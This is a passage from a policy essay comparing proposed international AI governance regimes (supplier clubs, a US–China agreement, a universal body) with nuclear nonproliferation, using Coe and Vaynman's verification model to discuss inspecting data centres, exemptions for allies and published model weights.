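China has proposed a universal alternative. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. China offered to host the organization in Shanghai. OpenAI's leaders had suggested in 2023 that the most powerful systems would eventually need something like the IAEA.

The best case for an international body is that it could win countries' consent. The United States set its tiers for chip exports alone, whereas a treaty could offer countries help with AI in return for accepting limits, as Article IV of the NPT does with nuclear energy. Inspectors who answer to many governments might also get into sensitive buildings more easily than a rival's officials would.

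Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a general promise to halt dangerous work would hold. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. They compare another universal design, a single international project to develop advanced AI, to the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. They report that policymakers have shown little interest in such a project.

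The IAEA began largely as a promoter of nuclear energy and grew into an inspectorate. An AI organisation set up to share technology could develop the same way, but this route would be slower, and the United States and China would probably have to agree first on what it should inspect.

### Suppliers, friends and willing members

The table gives a rough judgement of how each design fares on the four conditions.

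| Condition | Supplier club | US–China agreement | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Met for chips, for now | Met more securely, since both powers take part | Met only if the suppliers join |
| Powers that lose if their friends gain the technology | Less important while one side controls supply | Essential and largely unmet | Needed for enforcement |
| Voluntary compliance | Weak | Uncertain | Strongest |
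| Verification that protects secrets | Easiest, because it follows exports | Hardest | Depends on trust in the inspectors |

AI looks most like the nuclear case in its supply of chips. China makes some of its own, but its companies have also been using American chips remotely through data centres in other countries, which suggests that they still want more chips than China can supply. A club can exploit this dependence while it lasts, though every restriction gives China another reason to end it. Models are harder to control because many more companies can make good ones, and some give them away.

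The condition about friends is much further from being met. The superpowers wanted a nonproliferation treaty only after they found that nuclear-armed allies could defy them or drag them into a war. No American government seems to fear an ally's AI in that way yet. Officials announcing the November restrictions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) still described the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". In the collusion model's terms, the United States still places a high value on equipping its friends. This is closer to the 1950s, when the superpowers competed to hand out reactors, than to 1968.

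The United States and China both fear terrorists. That could support a narrow agreement on dangerous model weights, but it gives neither country a reason to restrain an ally. A disaster involving a friendly country's AI system might give them such a reason, much as the French and Chinese bombs did for the United States and the Soviet Union.

Voluntary compliance depends on what the rule forbids. Most countries could not afford to train a frontier system today, so a limit on the largest training runs would require them to give up almost nothing. A limit on buying chips would require them to give up much more, because they also want chips for ordinary business. A universal body that restricted only the largest runs would therefore probably find more willing members than a club that rationed hardware. Either would have a harder task than the NPT in one respect, because companies and governments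 expect to earn money from advanced AI, whereas countries that gave up the bomb did not lose an export industry.

### Why arms control is rare

Nuclear inspectors mostly watch reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and often civilian. Governments trying to limit other weapons have usually failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found this as puzzling as war, because both sides could save money by agreeing on limits. A government can address fears of secret cheating by allowing inspections that prove it is complying. But Coe and Vaynman argued that inspections are themselves the obstacle to agreement, because those thorough enough to rule out cheating may also reveal what the other side would need to win a war.

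An agreement has to meet two requirements in their model. The first is that cheating must be a bad bet. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a state will not cheat in secret if (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)*s* is at least *pg* − *k*, where:

- *p* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon before anyone reacts;
- *q* is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded;
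- *s* is what the cheat loses when the agreement ends;
- *g* is what it gains from having the weapon;
- *k* is the cost of the effort.

The agreement ends either way, because a successful cheat reveals its new weapon to benefit from it. If *p* is 0.2, *s* is 10, *g* is 35 and *k* is 1, the right side is 6 and the left side is 2 + 8*q*, so monitors must have at least an even chance of catching a cheat.

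The agreement must also be safe for the country being inspected. Suppose, in a simpler version of Coe and Vaynman's model, that the country has ten relevant sites and that opening each one adds 10 percentage points to *q*. It must open at least five. But each open site also gives the monitoring side information worth 2 units in a conflict, and the agreement is worth 12 units to that side. After seeing more than six sites, the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it knows than by keeping the agreement. Opening five or six sites therefore works for both sides. If the information from each site were worth 3 units, the safe maximum would be four, which is below the required five, so no agreement could satisfy both sides.

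If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, it could safely open as many sites as necessary. Coe and Vaynman showed that an agreement would then always be possible, no matter how tempting the weapon was.

The argument was tested on documents from three periods. In one, after the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, while the CIA was placing agents on inspection teams and backing attempts to overthrow him. Iraq therefore kept obstructing inspections of his palaces even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

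Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in civilian factories. Britain also feared that inspections would reveal how poorly armed it was, which would have worried the French, who relied on British protection.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better design can help. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory, so negotiators settled for much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

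These races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of spying may not explain all of the spending, since the rivals had many other reasons to distrust one another. The evidence is most convincing where officials said privately that they were refusing inspections to protect other secrets, as the British Admiralty did.

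### Checking a data centre

A large data centre is hard to hide because it draws a great deal of power and shows up on satellite images. But its purpose is hard to judge from outside, as an interwar aircraft factory's was, because the same chips may train a commercial chatbot one month and a military system the next.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors check compliance. The monitors might need to know how many chips each country has, how the chips are connected and what they are used for. From this, they could also learn how quickly each country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how its best laboratories organise their research. Daley adds that other countries would have to cooperate because they also host chips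 and cloud services.

If a lead in AI could become permanent, the lagging power would welcome such a warning, but the leading power would have little reason to give it. The prospect of a permanent lead would also make cheating more tempting. In the example above, raising *g* from 35 to 45 raises the necessary *q* to 0.75, so the country would have to open eight sites, two more than is safe.

Some remedies resemble the missile sensor. Chips could produce cryptographic records showing how much computation a run used without disclosing the method. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest AI inspectors that would read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that new tools of this kind do not always help, because technology that improves monitoring may also improve espionage. Daley applied this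 point to AI, arguing that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the data until it had better AI to analyse them. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thought it still a conjecture that their methods would work against a hostile state.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They could not agree, so that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Daley expects similar quarrels over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is worthless. Timing would also matter more, because monitors who discover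 a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished system can no longer prevent anything.

A simpler agreement might avoid inspections, as the naval treaties did, by capping the size or power supply of data centres and relying on satellites. It would have to cover commercial sites too, because satellites cannot show what a building's chips are computing. Coe and Vaynman considered a similar idea for the interwar period. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to distinguish civilian from military ones, but this could have disrupted ordinary life too much. A generous cap on data centres would do less harm than such a ban. It would also need less monitoring than a strict cap, since a small breach would matter less. Coe and Vaynman made the same point about limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons instead of none.

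A universal body could help by sending inspectors from neither side, and Coe and Vaynman thought this could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. But both powers would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq would give China good reason to hesitate.

### If a friend exceeds the limit

Suppose that ten states have agreed not to train systems above a certain limit, and the United States openly lets a friend, state 1, exceed it. If the states are like the more demanding ones in the earlier ten-state example, all the others will eventually exceed it too. But if only states 1 to 4 can train such systems, states 2, 3 and 4 drop out in turn, while states 5 to 10 are just as dissatisfied but cannot exceed the limit. The agreement then seems to stabilize with six members.

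Training then gets cheaper. State 5 wants six others to comply but sees only five doing so, and it trains its own system as soon as it can afford to. The rest do the same as they become able. An exemption could therefore do much of its damage years after it is granted, when people might blame something else.

AI may also make states less willing to accept exemptions. Most governments worried mainly about nuclear weapons in nearby countries, whereas an AI system that can hack computers or take over markets is a concern at any distance. Most states would then find an exemption for a great power's ally harder to ignore than Israel's was, even if that ally were far away.

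The United States might instead keep quiet about what its friend had done. Israel's bomb could deter enemies without being tested, but an AI system is useful mainly when people use it, and outsiders can measure a released system's performance. Suppose another government sees a 25 per cent chance that the friend has cheated. It tests a new system and finds performance that is three times as likely from a training run above the limit as from one below it. Its estimate rises to 50 per cent, and a second such result, if independent of the first, raises it to 75 per cent. AI companies release new systems every few months, so the secret might not last long unless the friend kept its best systems for internal use.

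On the other hand, the friend would have a better excuse than Israel had. It could say that it had stayed within the limit and used a more efficient method, which might well be true. The same uncertainty would harm honest states that used efficient methods, because they would appear to have exceeded the limit.

Whether China would exempt a friend in return depends on how much the American exemption threatened it. Soviet leaders could tolerate some distant nuclear arsenals, but model weights can be sent across a border in minutes, and American companies run data centres in many friendly countries. China might therefore see an exemption for Britain as a way for the United States to exempt itself. Few of China's own friends could train a frontier system without its help, so it would be more likely to respond by exceeding the limit itself or by publishing the weights of a strong model, which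 would equip all its friends at once. This is an inference from the collusion model, and the Cold War offers little direct evidence of the superpowers matching each other's exemptions.

The licensing scheme that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose includes a less provocative kind of exemption. Buyers with a strong record of compliance could earn it if they reported every resale or move of their chips. They would skip some paperwork but still have to obey the limit, and in principle a company from any eligible country could qualify. Kaplow's finding that governments already go easier on states with good treaty records suggests that governments could accept this standard. By contrast, the American rule of November 2026 bases its exclusion in the five named countries on where a company has its headquarters.

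### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies own most frontier AI systems. This makes enforcement easier at home, because a government can fine a company or search its offices, which it cannot do to a foreign state. But it makes an international agreement harder to carry out, because laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would do much of the work, and Daley pointed out that each has its own secrets and incentives. A government might also be more tempted to exempt a company its economy depends on than to exempt an ally, and the nuclear record offers little evidence about that kind of favouritism.

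Published weights are a more serious problem. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that publishing the weights of a system that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. The November 2026 rule nevertheless formally removed the American export controls on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

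Publication could also undo the work of a supplier club. Members that withhold their models gain time only until somebody outside the club publishes one nearly as good. The nuclear suppliers had an easier task, because a rival exporter had to build and ship every reactor separately.

Nuclear rules also restrict something fairly well defined. A test shows that a country has a bomb, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it cannot rule one out. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a specific definition. Computation used in training can be counted, but it is only a proxy for ability. Better methods get more from the same computation, and a finished system can gain new abilities if it spends longer on each answer. Governments would have to keep revising any limit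 on computation, and each revision would give friendly states another chance to ask for special terms.

Better methods also lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. If this cost fell by, for illustration, 90 percent a year, a system that cost $1 billion to train this year could be matched for $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. In Verdier's model, states that can easily afford a weapon demand a larger reward for giving it up. The founders of an AI regime would therefore have to offer or threaten more every year to hold the same members to the same level of ability.

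If costs fell anywhere near that fast, a regime that tried to forbid a fixed level of ability would soon have far too many companies to police. A regime could probably restrict only the newest and most expensive systems, and would have to let older abilities spread. An exemption would then give a friendly country a head start of perhaps a year or two, rather than the permanent status that the NPT gave its five nuclear powers. Rivals may resent the head start as much as they would a permanent status if they believe that a short lead could become a lasting one.
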